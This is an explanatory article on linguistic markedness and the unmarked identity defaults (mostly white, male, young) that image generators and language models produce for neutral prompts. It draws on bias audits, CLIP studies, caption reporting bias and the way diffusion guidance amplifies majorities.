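# Unmarked defaults in generative models and how safety measures affect them

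## What does it mean for an identity to be unmarked?

A text-to-image system makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt, which is always less specific than the picture. Someone who types "a nurse at a desk" has not mentioned sex, skin colour, age or country, but the picture has to show a person of some apparent sex and age in a particular kind of room. The system's default for an attribute is what it produces, over many pictures, when the prompt leaves that attribute open. Researchers measure defaults with neutral prompts, which do not state the attribute under study, and compare the results with those from explicit prompts, which do ("a male nurse at a desk"). This explicit prompt is also counter-stereotypical, because the stereotype is that nurses are women.

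Linguists have called categories "marked" or "unmarked" since the 1930s. In a contrast between categories, the unmarked one is what people assume when a speaker does not specify, while speakers name a marked one explicitly. Some linguists now want to abandon the idea, and extending it from words to social groups changed its meaning considerably. Calling a generator's defaults "unmarked" may therefore label them without explaining them.

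### From sounds to social groups

The simplest examples are pairs of words. "Lioness" can only refer to a female. "Lion" can refer to a male, in contrast with "lioness", or to any member of the species, so a tourist who photographed a lioness can truthfully say they photographed a lion. *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) compares "nurse" and "male nurse" with "priest" and "priestess". In both pairs, the longer term refers to the sex that is less common in the profession. The specific term doesn't always contain the general one. The encyclopedia entry *Marked and Unmarked Terms* gives the example of "horse", the general term, and "mare", which refers only to females.

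Nikolai Trubetzkoy introduced the distinction between marked and unmarked for speech sounds. In some pairs, one sound has a feature that the other lacks, as a nasal vowel has nasality and an oral vowel does not. He called the sound with the feature mark-bearing, and identified it by looking at positions where a language allows no contrast. At the end of a German syllable, t can occur and d cannot, which makes d the marked sound. Roman Jakobson extended the idea to meaning in 1932. The Russian word *oslitsa* means a female donkey, while *osël* does not specify sex. Bybee explains in *Markedness* that an unmarked form of this sort has two readings: a general one, on which the contrast is irrelevant, and a specific one, on which the missing mark signals the opposite. When asked whether an animal is an *oslitsa*, a Russian speaker who answers "No, an *osël*" means that it is male. A sentence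 can keep the general reading, but a picture of a nurse has to give the nurse a particular appearance.

In a 1930 letter to Trubetzkoy, Jakobson applied the idea beyond grammar, to the Chekists, the Soviet political police. They assumed that everyone supported the anti-Bolshevik White Guard unless there was proof otherwise in the individual case, so loyalty to the Soviets was the marked element. Wurzel quotes the letter as an epigraph in *On Markedness*.

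In 1966, Joseph Greenberg counted forms in Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French texts and found singular nouns about three times as frequent as plurals. His counts suggest that unmarked forms, such as the singular, tend to be more frequent than marked ones. Unmarked forms also tend to be shorter and more irregular. Greenberg also noticed that a people's word for "human being" is often the word for its own members. In Maidu, an indigenous language of California, *majdy* means a human being or a Maidu person, while a white person is a *wolem majdy*, which makes white the marked category.

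Linda Waugh, in *Marked and unmarked* (1982), argued that semioticians had modelled markedness on sounds and should model it on meaning instead. Her theory also covered social categories. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, cite her example of heterosexuality as unmarked and homosexuality as marked. The sociologist Wayne Brekhus (1998), in *Sociology of the unmarked*, complained that American sociologists gave most of their attention to uncommon and politically salient features of social life, although the unmarked makes up the vast majority of it. Brekhus (2024) lists applications of the marked/unmarked distinction to sexual identity, cognition and risk. Macrae (2018), in *Taken for Granted*, a review of Eviatar Zerubavel's book of the same name, cites the everyday term "working mom", which has no matching "working dad".

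*Masculine Defaults* (Cheryan and Markus, 2020) moves furthest from language, since the unmarked thing it describes is a standard of behaviour that passes for neutral. Cheryan and Markus say a culture has a masculine default when it values, rewards, or regards as normal, neutral or necessary a characteristic associated with the male gender role. One of their cases is the computer science department of Harvey Mudd College, a small science and engineering school in the United States, which used to favour students who arrived with programming experience. The preference made no mention of gender, but men are more likely than women to have taken programming courses before college. The department split its introductory course by experience and made several other changes, and the women's share of its degrees rose from 10% in 2006 to 55% in 2016. Because it made these changes together, the case does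 not show how much each one mattered. Cheryan and Markus add that masculine defaults are local (in Korea the male role is more communal than the female one). They also concede that much American research on masculinity and femininity has studied middle- and upper-class white people, so a finding about "women" may be a finding about white women, with whiteness as the unmarked default in the research itself.

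### Three senses of "unmarked"

"Unmarked" now covers at least three properties. A category may be called unmarked because speakers use no extra word or ending for it, because it is the more frequent one, or because its name can stand for the whole class. These properties are easy to conflate. Comrie, in *Markedness*, uses "more usual", "more expected" and "more natural" together to describe the unmarked value. Because "lion" has all three properties, it is a popular but rather misleading example.

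Other words have only some of the properties of an unmarked term. "Ten" is more frequent than "hundred", but nobody takes it to include hundreds. "King" has no added ending, but it cannot stand for both kings and queens, since a queen is not a female king. In Welsh, the bare form *plu* means "feathers", and speakers add an ending to get *pluen*, a single feather, because they mostly talk about feathers in the plural.

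Unmarked terms also differ in how readily they can stand for the whole class, as Haspelmath shows with a series of tests. An English speaker can say "I saw a lion" and add that it was a lioness. A German speaker cannot comfortably do the same with *Arzt* (doctor) and *Ärztin* (female doctor), although the plural *Ärzte* can refer to a mixed group. English "man" includes women only in general statements about humanity.

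These distinctions matter when describing a generator's behaviour. The English word "doctor" has no gendered ending and includes both sexes, so grammar gives no reason to draw a man. Likewise, "woman" includes Black women. If a system returns mostly white women for "a woman", it in effect treats an inclusive word as a narrow one, and the cause must lie outside the word's meaning.

### Haspelmath's objection

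Haspelmath thinks linguists should stop using the term "markedness". He distinguishes twelve senses, grouped under complexity, difficulty, abnormality and a correlation among several properties, and finds that most linguists use one or a few of them without noticing the rest. Clearer definitions could fix that ambiguity. His more serious argument is that frequency of use explains most of the patterns in grammar and vocabulary that linguists attribute to markedness.

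People economize by shortening the expressions they use often and naming rarer things by adding words to common expressions. This is why English speakers call a hen's egg an "egg" but an ostrich's egg an "ostrich egg". When the frequencies change, the extra word can move to the expression for the thing now mentioned less often. Several Mayan languages of Chiapas, Mexico, had a word *čih* for deer, and when Europeans introduced sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". Sheep then became important in local life, and *čih* on its own now means a sheep. Speakers of Tzotzil can add a word for "wild" when they mean a deer. Frequency explains the whole change without the concept of markedness.

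Haspelmath uses word counts to defend the claim that frequent use makes a word unmarked, against the objection that unmarked words are frequent because they are also used where the contrast does not matter, as in "How deep is it?" Per million words of English, "long" occurs 392 times and "short" 198 times, while "deep" occurs 97 times and "shallow" 15 times. Such questions can hardly account for the sixfold difference between "deep" and "shallow", so the argument is convincing, at least for adjectives.

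The objection applies less fully to people, for two reasons. First, Haspelmath means frequency in texts, which he insists often has little to do with frequency in the world. "Beetle" is a much rarer word than "dog", though the world has many more beetles. Second, some defaults don't come from counting. Haspelmath suggests that the assumption made by Jakobson's Chekists came from "paranoid imagination of frequency asymmetries". He sets such factors aside as irrelevant to language, but they may be relevant to race or gender. Bybee, who takes account of his paper, agrees that the terms have become too general to be scientifically useful, but finds that no single explanation covers all the asymmetries in grammar, because frequency, meaning and the history of the forms each contribute.

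Bybee's account of that history describes a mechanism that also applies well to identity. A bare noun comes to mean "exactly one" only after speakers habitually add an ending whenever they mean several. Hearers then infer from a missing ending that the speaker means one. Haspelmath explains *majdy* in much the same way, since a speaker who had meant an outsider would have said so.

### What markedness would add to frequency

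Markedness depends on more than how often a group appears. Developers train image generators on pictures paired with captions, and the people who write captions choose what to mention. A count of the training images is therefore not enough to predict the default.

Take an invented set of 100 photographs of doctors, 70 of men and 30 of women. If every caption reads "a doctor", a model that reproduces its data faithfully will draw a man for that prompt 70% of the time. Now let the captions read "a female doctor" for 20 of the 30 women and leave the rest as they were. Eighty pictures still have the bare caption, 70 of them show men, and the default rises to 87.5% without any change in the pictures. In general, let p be the share of men among the pictures, m the probability that a caption leaves out the sex of a man, and f the probability that it leaves out the sex of a woman. Then:

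share of men under the bare caption = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·f)

If m and f are equal, they cancel out, and only the numbers of pictures of men and women matter. If f is smaller than m, men's share of the default is larger than their share of the pictures. Men can be the default even without being the majority. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and the bare caption is used for every man (m = 1) but only a third of the women (f = 1/3), it goes with a man 75% of the time. Real models will not follow the formula exactly, partly because they also learn about "doctor" from captions like "a female doctor".

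Haspelmath could rightly answer that this is still a matter of frequency, that of words alongside pictures. The claim to test is therefore narrower, that a default depends on how often people leave an identity unstated as well as on how many members of the group appear. If so, changing the captions on the same pictures should change the default.

The claim also has consequences for prompts that do name an identity. People tend to write "female doctor" or "Black family" when the identity is part of the picture's subject, so these words in a prompt should affect more than the attribute itself, perhaps also the clothing or setting. Marked identities should also appear far more often than unmarked ones in the text that a word-based filter checks, because people seldom write the unmarked ones down. If the number of images of each identity predicts all of this equally well, the concept of an unmarked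 identity adds no explanation. If a default is stronger than the images and captions would lead us to expect, it would need another cause, in the training method or the developers' choices.

For a generator, the "majority" is the group that predominates in the data or the group that writers conventionally leave unnamed. These can be different groups, as the example with equal numbers shows, and both depend on who is writing. Neither has to be a large majority of humanity; white people are a minority, and men are not a large majority. CLIP, a model that measures the similarity of images and texts by placing them in one space, learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the English-language internet. Wolfe and Caliskan found that it is far more likely to label white faces simply "person" than other faces. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger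 and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to countries. Its Contextual Markedness Score measures how far a system's wording departs from what it produces when the prompt names no country.

### How an image system works, and where safety measures act

In a text-to-image system, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its content, and an image generator turns those numbers into a picture. In the common design, called diffusion, the generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt. Some newer systems instead build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Both designs involve random choices, called sampling, so the same prompt yields a different picture each time, and one picture is not evidence of a default. A sampling setting that ties the picture more tightly to the prompt usually reduces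 variety, and may turn a tendency in the data into something close to a rule.

Developers can add a safety measure at five places:

- The training data. A training-data filter is a rule or classifier that removes items before training begins.
- The incoming prompt. A prompt filter blocks a request on the basis of its text. It may be a list of words or a guardrail model, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe.
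- The wording of the prompt. In prompt rewriting, the system changes the user's prompt before it makes the image. Urman and colleagues note that users typically cannot switch this step off, and that the web versions do not show them the new wording.
- The model's own refusal. Where a language model handles the request, it may decline to produce the picture.
- The finished image. An output filter is a classifier that blocks a picture after the generator has made it.

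Any of the blocking measures can over-block, or stop harmless content, and what they stop depends on the information they use. A prompt filter uses only the prompt's words, as does a refusal based on the wording of the request. Either can react to "Black woman", but not to the unstated race when a user types "woman" and expects a white one. Prompt rewriting can add an identity that the user never mentioned. An output filter checks the picture, where everyone has an appearance even if the prompt didn't specify one. A training-data filter acts before all of these and can change the default itself, because it changes which people and captions remain in the data.

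## Whom do generators draw when the prompt says only "a person"?

For several years, generators seemed to draw a white man by default. In an audit from early 2026, two commercial generators both still drew white people about 96% of the time, but one drew mostly men and the other almost only women. The idea of an unmarked category predicts the racial default, but it cannot predict both gender defaults.

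### The white male default, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, before the general release of its image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI and outside experts it had invited to look for faults found that the system tended to produce white men by default, according to a news report that Machine Learning Times reprinted. OpenAI also published a document on the system's risks and limitations. According to *No quick fix*, from America's Black Holocaust Museum, its examples included the caption "a builder", which produced only men, and "a flight attendant", which produced only women. A strong occupational stereotype could therefore override the male default. That July, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI announced a correction for prompts that don't specify race or gender.

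Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used prompts that didn't mention an occupation. With the open model Stable Diffusion 2.1, they made 50 images for "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 for each of 135 prompts that named a gender, a continent or a country. They used CLIP to score how similar the sets were, averaging the scores of 2,500 image pairs for each comparison. The "person" images had a similarity score of 0.64 with the images of men, 0.59 with those of women and 0.41 with those of people of nonbinary gender. The score was 0.77 with images of people from the United States, but 0.31 with images of people from Papua New Guinea.

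These scores measure similarity, not the share of men among the 50 people, and the difference between 0.64 and 0.59 is small. The geographic result is much firmer. Ghosh and Caliskan also compared the images by eye and found light-skinned faces in the "person" set. A similar default appeared when the prompt named a continent but no country. Images of "a person from Oceania" resembled images of Australians (0.77) far more than images of Papua New Guineans (0.31).

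OpenAI later published results for two of its generators in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), using prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". DALL-E 3 drew 86% men and 90% white people, while the newer 4o image generation drew 79% men and 67% white people. OpenAI also repeated each prompt 20 times. With the newer system, only 46% of prompts produced more than one gender, while 85% produced at least two racial categories. When the prompt asked for a group, such as three construction workers, the share of men fell to 56%.

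### Balestri's audit

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each system with default settings and kept all 3,200 images. In a sample of 400, chance usually shifts a percentage by no more than five points, which is far too little to explain the differences between the two systems' gender defaults.

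DeepFace, a free program for analysing faces, estimated each person's gender, race and age. It labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's people white. It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people Black or Asian, and labelled 38 of GPT's people Black and six Asian. Gemini drew mostly women (93.7%), while GPT drew mostly men (70.6%). The table gives the results by prompt, with average skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

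| Prompt | GPT: men | Gemini: men | GPT: skin tone | Gemini: skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |

Balestri chose these four phrases because people commonly treat them as interchangeable, but GPT drew 99.2% men for "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone". Its overall figure of 70.6% men therefore depends on the choice of prompts, and would be 85% without "someone". Pooling the two systems gives 61.5% women, which is not representative of either.

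Both systems also favoured young adults. The average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, with few children or old people.

None of these pictures is a mistake on its own. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) propose the term "attribute hallucination" for a property that a model adds without any basis in the prompt, such as making a doctor male. But a realistic picture of a doctor has to add details like this, so even an unbiased generator would hallucinate by this definition. The repetition is what needs explaining, as when GPT drew about 397 men in 400 attempts at "a human being".

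### Skin tone behind the label "white"

Race labels are crude, so Balestri also measured skin colour. Warm lighting can make the same skin look darker, so the images were first corrected for light. Balestri evened out the contrast in each image and blended the result half and half with the original, then treated the brightest background pixels as white and adjusted the colours to match. Balestri left the face out of this estimate so that a large area of warm-coloured skin wouldn't distort it.

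Balestri then used a program that locates 468 points on a face to mark out the skin, excluding the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. Balestri sorted the skin pixels into four colour groups, averaged the largest groups, and matched the result to the nearest colour on three standard scales.

The Fitzpatrick scale divides skin into six types, from the palest (I) to the darkest (VI). For every prompt, about nine in ten of the people GPT drew were type I or II, and none were type V or VI. When the prompt was "a person", only 28.4% of the people Gemini drew were type I or II, while 53.5% were type III and 17.5% were type IV.

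Gemini and GPT produced quite different skin tones, even though nearly the same share of their people were labeled white. Gemini may draw many white people with tanned or olive skin, or DeepFace may label ambiguous faces as white, in which case Gemini's 95.9% would be too high. GPT's figure is more reliable because the race labels and skin measurements agree.

Balestri also reports that the women in the images had darker skin than the men, and suggests that makeup is part of the reason, since blush and contouring add warm colour to the cheeks. The averages by prompt give reason to doubt that gender and skin tone are linked in general. "Someone" was the only prompt for which GPT drew mostly women, and it had the lightest average skin tone of GPT's four prompts. Gemini drew almost only women for both "a person" and "someone", yet the average skin tones for the two prompts differ by 0.65 points.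 Much of the apparent link may come from combining results from one generator that draws darker-skinned women and another that draws lighter-skinned men.

### What the opposite gender defaults mean for the theory

The racial result is what we would expect if whiteness is unmarked. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP readily labels a white face as just "person", and these generators draw a white face when given only that word. However, Balestri had no access to the training data, and a large surplus of white people in the images could produce the same result even if people captioned all races the same way.

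Gender is harder to explain by linguistic defaults. Experiments that Balestri cites found that generic masculine forms make people think of men even after instructions to read them generically. If generators simply inherited this male default from language, GPT and Gemini should both have drawn mostly men. GPT did so for three of the four prompts, and Gemini for none. Both received the same English prompts, so the difference must come from the companies' data, training or product design.

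Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected for a male bias in its data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to the uncurated internet. The audit does not test this. It would be surprising if an effort to make the pictures more diverse led to 99% women for "a person" and no Black people in 1,600 images, though Google could have corrected for gender alone. Another possibility, also untested, is that Google trained the model towards pictures that users like, and that these often show young women.

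Technical choices with no social purpose can also affect whom a model draws. *DefaultShift* (2026) compares image models with versions that developers have modified to run faster. On 32 occupation prompts, one fast version, Turbo, shifted both the gender and skin-tone defaults, while another, Lightning, had no clear effect on either.

GPT's sensitivity to wording is easier to reconcile with the theory, at least in its caption-based form, because the formula for men's share under a bare caption applies to one phrase at a time. If people write "someone" under different pictures from those they describe as "a human being", each phrase will have its own default. Balestri describes neutral prompts as probes that reveal the centre of a model's representation of people, but for gender, GPT seems to have several centres rather than one default human.

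### Limits of the measurements

DeepFace classifies people by appearance and has only two gender labels, so it could not identify nonbinary people, the group furthest from "person" in Ghosh and Caliskan's scores. Its labels for men and women seem good enough. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used DeepFace on pictures of people at work, and when one of them labelled 50 images by hand, the labels matched on 48. Neither their study nor Balestri's reports such a check for race, but the race labels have some indirect support. DeepFace labelled only 59.1% of the people in Gupta and Brown's pictures white, so Balestri's 96% does not come from a program that labels nearly everyone white.

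The word "photorealistic" is a less obvious problem. People use it for paintings and computer renderings that look like photographs, but seldom for ordinary photographs. It may therefore steer a generator towards digital art and the subjects that digital artists prefer. Running the same prompts without the word would test this.

Balestri also treated both systems as black boxes. If either one rewrites prompts before it makes the image, the audit measured the combined effect of the rewriting and the image generation. The figures come from a single date, and companies in this market replace their models within months.

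### Newer image models

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) came out on 21 April, less than three months after the date of Balestri's model versions, and ChatGPT Images 2.5 followed in September. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists how often the system blocks sexual, violent or hateful images but has no figures for default gender, race or skin tone, so it does not update the shares that OpenAI published in 2025.

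Outside researchers continued to audit image models later in 2026. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports stereotyped defaults in GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, among others. Gupta and Brown studied four older versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five neutral wordings, one of which was "a person working as a" followed by the occupation. Across 8,000 images, 76.4% of the people were men. The share of men rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 81.0% in the later SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The share of white people was highest in the newest version, at 62.0%.

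Even for ten occupations historically associated with women, 57.6% of the people in the images were men. Women make up 82% of social workers in the United States, but only 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 were women. A model that merely exaggerated each occupation's stereotype would have drawn nearly all women. These models therefore seem to draw men by default, and the occupation only partly overrides that default. However, workforce statistics cannot replace a count of the training images.

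Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that never mentioned attractiveness. American adults rated faces from 25 of them. Twenty-three generators had enough rated images to compare with photographs of real people, and the raters found the faces from all 23 more attractive than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

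The study also gives a reason for caution about automated audits. Alvero and colleagues' automated measures showed Midjourney's faces moving closer to real photographs between versions 6 and 8, but human raters saw the gap widen from 0.97 to 1.62 points.

### Animal characters in AI-written stories

Unlike an image generator, a writer can leave a character's gender open. For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) used this freedom to test six language models at the University of Washington. Each model continued a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. They generated 50 stories for each combination, 23,800 in all.

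A program identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 200 stories. The researchers used an earlier survey for comparison. In that survey, 1,327 readers of The Pudding, an online data-journalism publication, completed nearly the same story, but the destination was always the river.

| Author of the stories | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
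|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| OLMo3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| All six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

Only 513 stories had a female animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear. When the models gave the animal a gender, it was male 95% of the time. Destination and temperature made little difference overall.

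Finkley and colleagues conclude that neutral language can make masculine bias worse. They say the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but that figure compares the models' stories from all four settings with people's river stories. In the river stories alone, the models' share of female characters was about a fifth of people's, and their share of male characters was also lower. The models used gendered pronouns less often than people did, especially female ones. Among characters with a gender, 8% were female in the models' river stories and 25% in people's. Neutrality therefore made the remaining gendered characters more heavily male without, on average, adding male characters, although GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 did write far more male characters than people did.

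In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias where the text is ambiguous. That is plausible, but "it" is also ordinary English for an animal, and people gave no gender in nearly half of their stories. OpenAI's models also moved in the opposite direction, with the newer GPT-5.1 neutral much less often than GPT-4o. Since OLMo3 is open source, researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing its stories before and after the training that shapes how it responds to users.

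## Why do models fill the gap with the majority?

An image generator learns to associate a bare word such as "doctor" mainly with people whose gender and race nobody thought worth mentioning. Guidance, a setting that makes the image follow the prompt more closely, can then turn a moderate majority into an overwhelming one, and training on human preferences may increase the imbalance further. Researchers have tested parts of this account on open models, many of them old, but it is still an inference for the commercial systems in Balestri's audit.

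### What captions leave out

Reporting bias is the difference between how often something occurs and how often people mention it. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, but they will mention a green one.

A milder version of the earlier doctor example has 1,000 photographs, 700 of men and 300 of women. The captions state the gender of 2% of the men and 20% of the women, which is 14 men and 60 women. The captions for the other 686 men and 240 women read only "doctor", so men make up 74% of the photographs with bare captions, compared with 70% of all the photographs. A model has to learn what "female doctor" looks like largely from the 60 women whose captions state their gender, and they are an unusual sample because someone found their gender worth stating.

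In this example the photographs do most of the work and the captions add only four points. Real captions can be more lopsided. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with LAION, the public collection of web images and captions behind both versions. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. At those rates, a collection with equal numbers of male and female mechanics would have 69% men under its bare captions. (The count of gendered captions also relied on first names, so it covers more than phrases like "female mechanic".)

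Seshadri and colleagues tested whether the model exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four neutral prompts, and measured how much further the pictures were from an even gender split than the training images. The result depended heavily on which training images they used for comparison.

| Training images compared with version 1.4's pictures | Average exaggeration, in percentage points |
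|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender information | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

The effect is clearest for engineers. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images, but only 10% of those whose captions didn't mention gender. Women were also 10% of the engineers the model drew. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, the model's average exaggeration of gender imbalances fell to 0.68 percentage points.

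This is good evidence that the model largely reproduces the pictures that go with similar wording. It is weaker evidence for reporting bias in particular, because leaving out the gendered captions removed only about a third of the apparent exaggeration. The study did not include the direct test, which is to change the captions and retrain the model. It also excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the training images and the generated ones, where a general male default would be easiest to see.

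The more women an occupation's training images showed, the less often its captions included a word for female (a correlation of −0.46). This reporting bias should strengthen a female default for mostly female occupations. Yet in Gupta and Brown's audit, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew only 22% of social workers as women. Reporting bias does not explain that result unless the model's training images of social workers showed mostly men.

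The evidence about captions is less direct for race. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used the model BLIP to caption standardized portraits. The captions mentioned race or ethnicity for up to 36% of the Asian people and up to 18% of the Black people, and never for the white people. BLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so its captions probably reflect what people write, but these figures don't measure human captions directly.

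### How guidance enlarges a majority

A model that followed its captions would draw 74% men in the doctor example. GPT drew 99.2% men for "a human being" in Balestri's audit, and both systems drew about 96% white people. Guidance could explain shares this extreme even if the data were more mixed.

At every step of removing noise, a diffusion model with guidance makes two estimates of the noise, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the rule in this form, where w is the guidance scale:

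guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the sampler uses the estimate with the prompt unchanged. Above 1 it overshoots that estimate, which developers accept because the pictures come out sharper and match the prompt more closely.

In an idealised form, guidance changes the probability of a picture x for a prompt c to

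p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x)^(1−w) · p(x|c)^w

where p(x) is the picture's probability with an empty prompt and ∝ means "in proportion to". To apply this to men and women, assume that all pictures of men fit the prompt equally well, and likewise all pictures of women. The odds of drawing a man are then the odds without the prompt, raised to the power 1 − w, times the odds with the prompt, raised to the power w. If the empty prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, its odds are 1 and drop out. The odds with the prompt are 686 to 240, or 2.86. At w = 3 they become 2.86³, about 23 to 1, and the share of men rises from 74% to 96%.

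The result changes completely with the split under the empty prompt:

| Men with an empty prompt | Men for "doctor", w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 80% | 74% | 59% | 28% |

Guidance enlarges whatever difference the prompt makes to a group's share, and that difference need not favour the majority. If "doctor" makes men slightly less common than they are without a prompt, guidance makes them less common still, and they can end up in the minority. If the prompt does not change the share, guidance does not change it either. A prompt like "a person" might hardly change the racial split among pictures of people. Guidance would then add little to the white default, unless captions that say "person" without further description accompany white faces more often than captions in general do.

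Equal fit within each group is a strong assumption. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, prove that the idealised shares stay fixed at every scale if the fit between picture and prompt has the same distribution in every group. Equal averages are not enough. Suppose men and women are equally common with and without the prompt, and every picture of a woman has a fit of 1, while half of the pictures of men have a fit of 0.5 and half 1.5. At w = 3, the men's average weight is (0.5³ + 1.5³)/2 = 1.75, against 1 for the women, so the men's share rises from 50% to 64%.

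Kim and colleagues also tested this experimentally. In FLUX.2, a recent image generator, raising the guidance scale moved the group shares further towards the majority. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that developers had balanced at one scale became unbalanced at others. The researchers then shifted the numerical representation of the empty prompt along the direction that separates "male" from "female". Larger shifts had a greater effect on how the gender shares varied with guidance scale, and a shift of the right size kept the shares nearly constant across scales. These results match what the table would lead us to expect, so the role of guidance in these models has been shown by experiment as well as by the formula.

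The formula's exact numbers are less reliable. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) showed that two standard samplers do not produce the idealised distribution when they use guidance. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) worked out what one of these samplers produces in a simplified case, where the pictures for a prompt form several clusters and the pictures without a prompt form a single broad cloud. In that case, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster from the centre. It also crowds the pictures towards the one that the sampler makes when it starts from zero noise, but only up to a limit.

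Their equations give the share of men among the doctors as Φ(√w · Φ⁻¹(0.74)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, if men and women are treated as two well-separated clusters along one dimension. At w = 3 the share is 87%, compared with 96% under the idealised formula, and at w = 7 it is 96%, compared with 99.9%. The majority still grows, but more slowly.

None of this establishes how much guidance contributed to Balestri's results, which could also come from the data or from later training.

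### White faces and the word "person" in CLIP

CLIP labels white faces as just "a person" more often than other faces, which fits the idea that people leave whiteness out of captions. Wolfe and Caliskan tested this in 2022 on photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces from seven racial or ethnic groups. They had CLIP rank "a photo of a person" against labels that named a group, such as "a photo of a Black person". The plain label ranked highest for 47.9% of white faces, 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces, and under 16.8% of Middle Eastern faces.

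In a similar test with gender labels, CLIP gave the plain label to 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. With age labels, it gave the plain label to more than half of the people in their thirties, but to only 6.7% of those over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten. The ages that most often got the plain label are close to those of the people in Balestri's pictures. Being unmarked is a matter of degree here, since CLIP still gave a racial label to about half of the white faces and a gender label to nearly three quarters of the men.

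In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP for hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group, as in the American "one-drop rule". They blended faces of people who identified as Black, Asian or Latino into white faces, in steps of 5%, and looked at which label CLIP preferred at the halfway point. Among women, CLIP preferred the minority label for 69.7% of the Black–white blends, 75.8% of the Latina–white blends and 89.1% of the Asian–white blends. Among men, it did so for only 53.8% of the Black–white blends, and they found no hypodescent for Asian–white or Latino–white blends.

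More tellingly, a face's similarity to "person" across the blends correlated much more strongly with its similarity to "White" (0.60 to 0.82) than with its similarity to the other groups' labels (0.11 to 0.40). In the Black–white series for men, the average similarity to "White" hardly changed from one end to the other, while the similarity to "Black" changed with the proportions of the blend. CLIP seems to represent Blackness as a feature that a face can have, and whiteness as little more than being a person, much as one sound in Trubetzkoy's pairs has a mark that the other lacks.

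OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so a surplus of white people in that data could also explain these results. The studies also date from 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 encode prompts with CLIP's text encoder. The later SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 still use CLIP-type text encoders, though Stable Diffusion 3 also uses a separate language model. The commercial systems Balestri audited may not contain CLIP, so for them the CLIP studies show what a model can learn from web captions, but not necessarily how those systems work.

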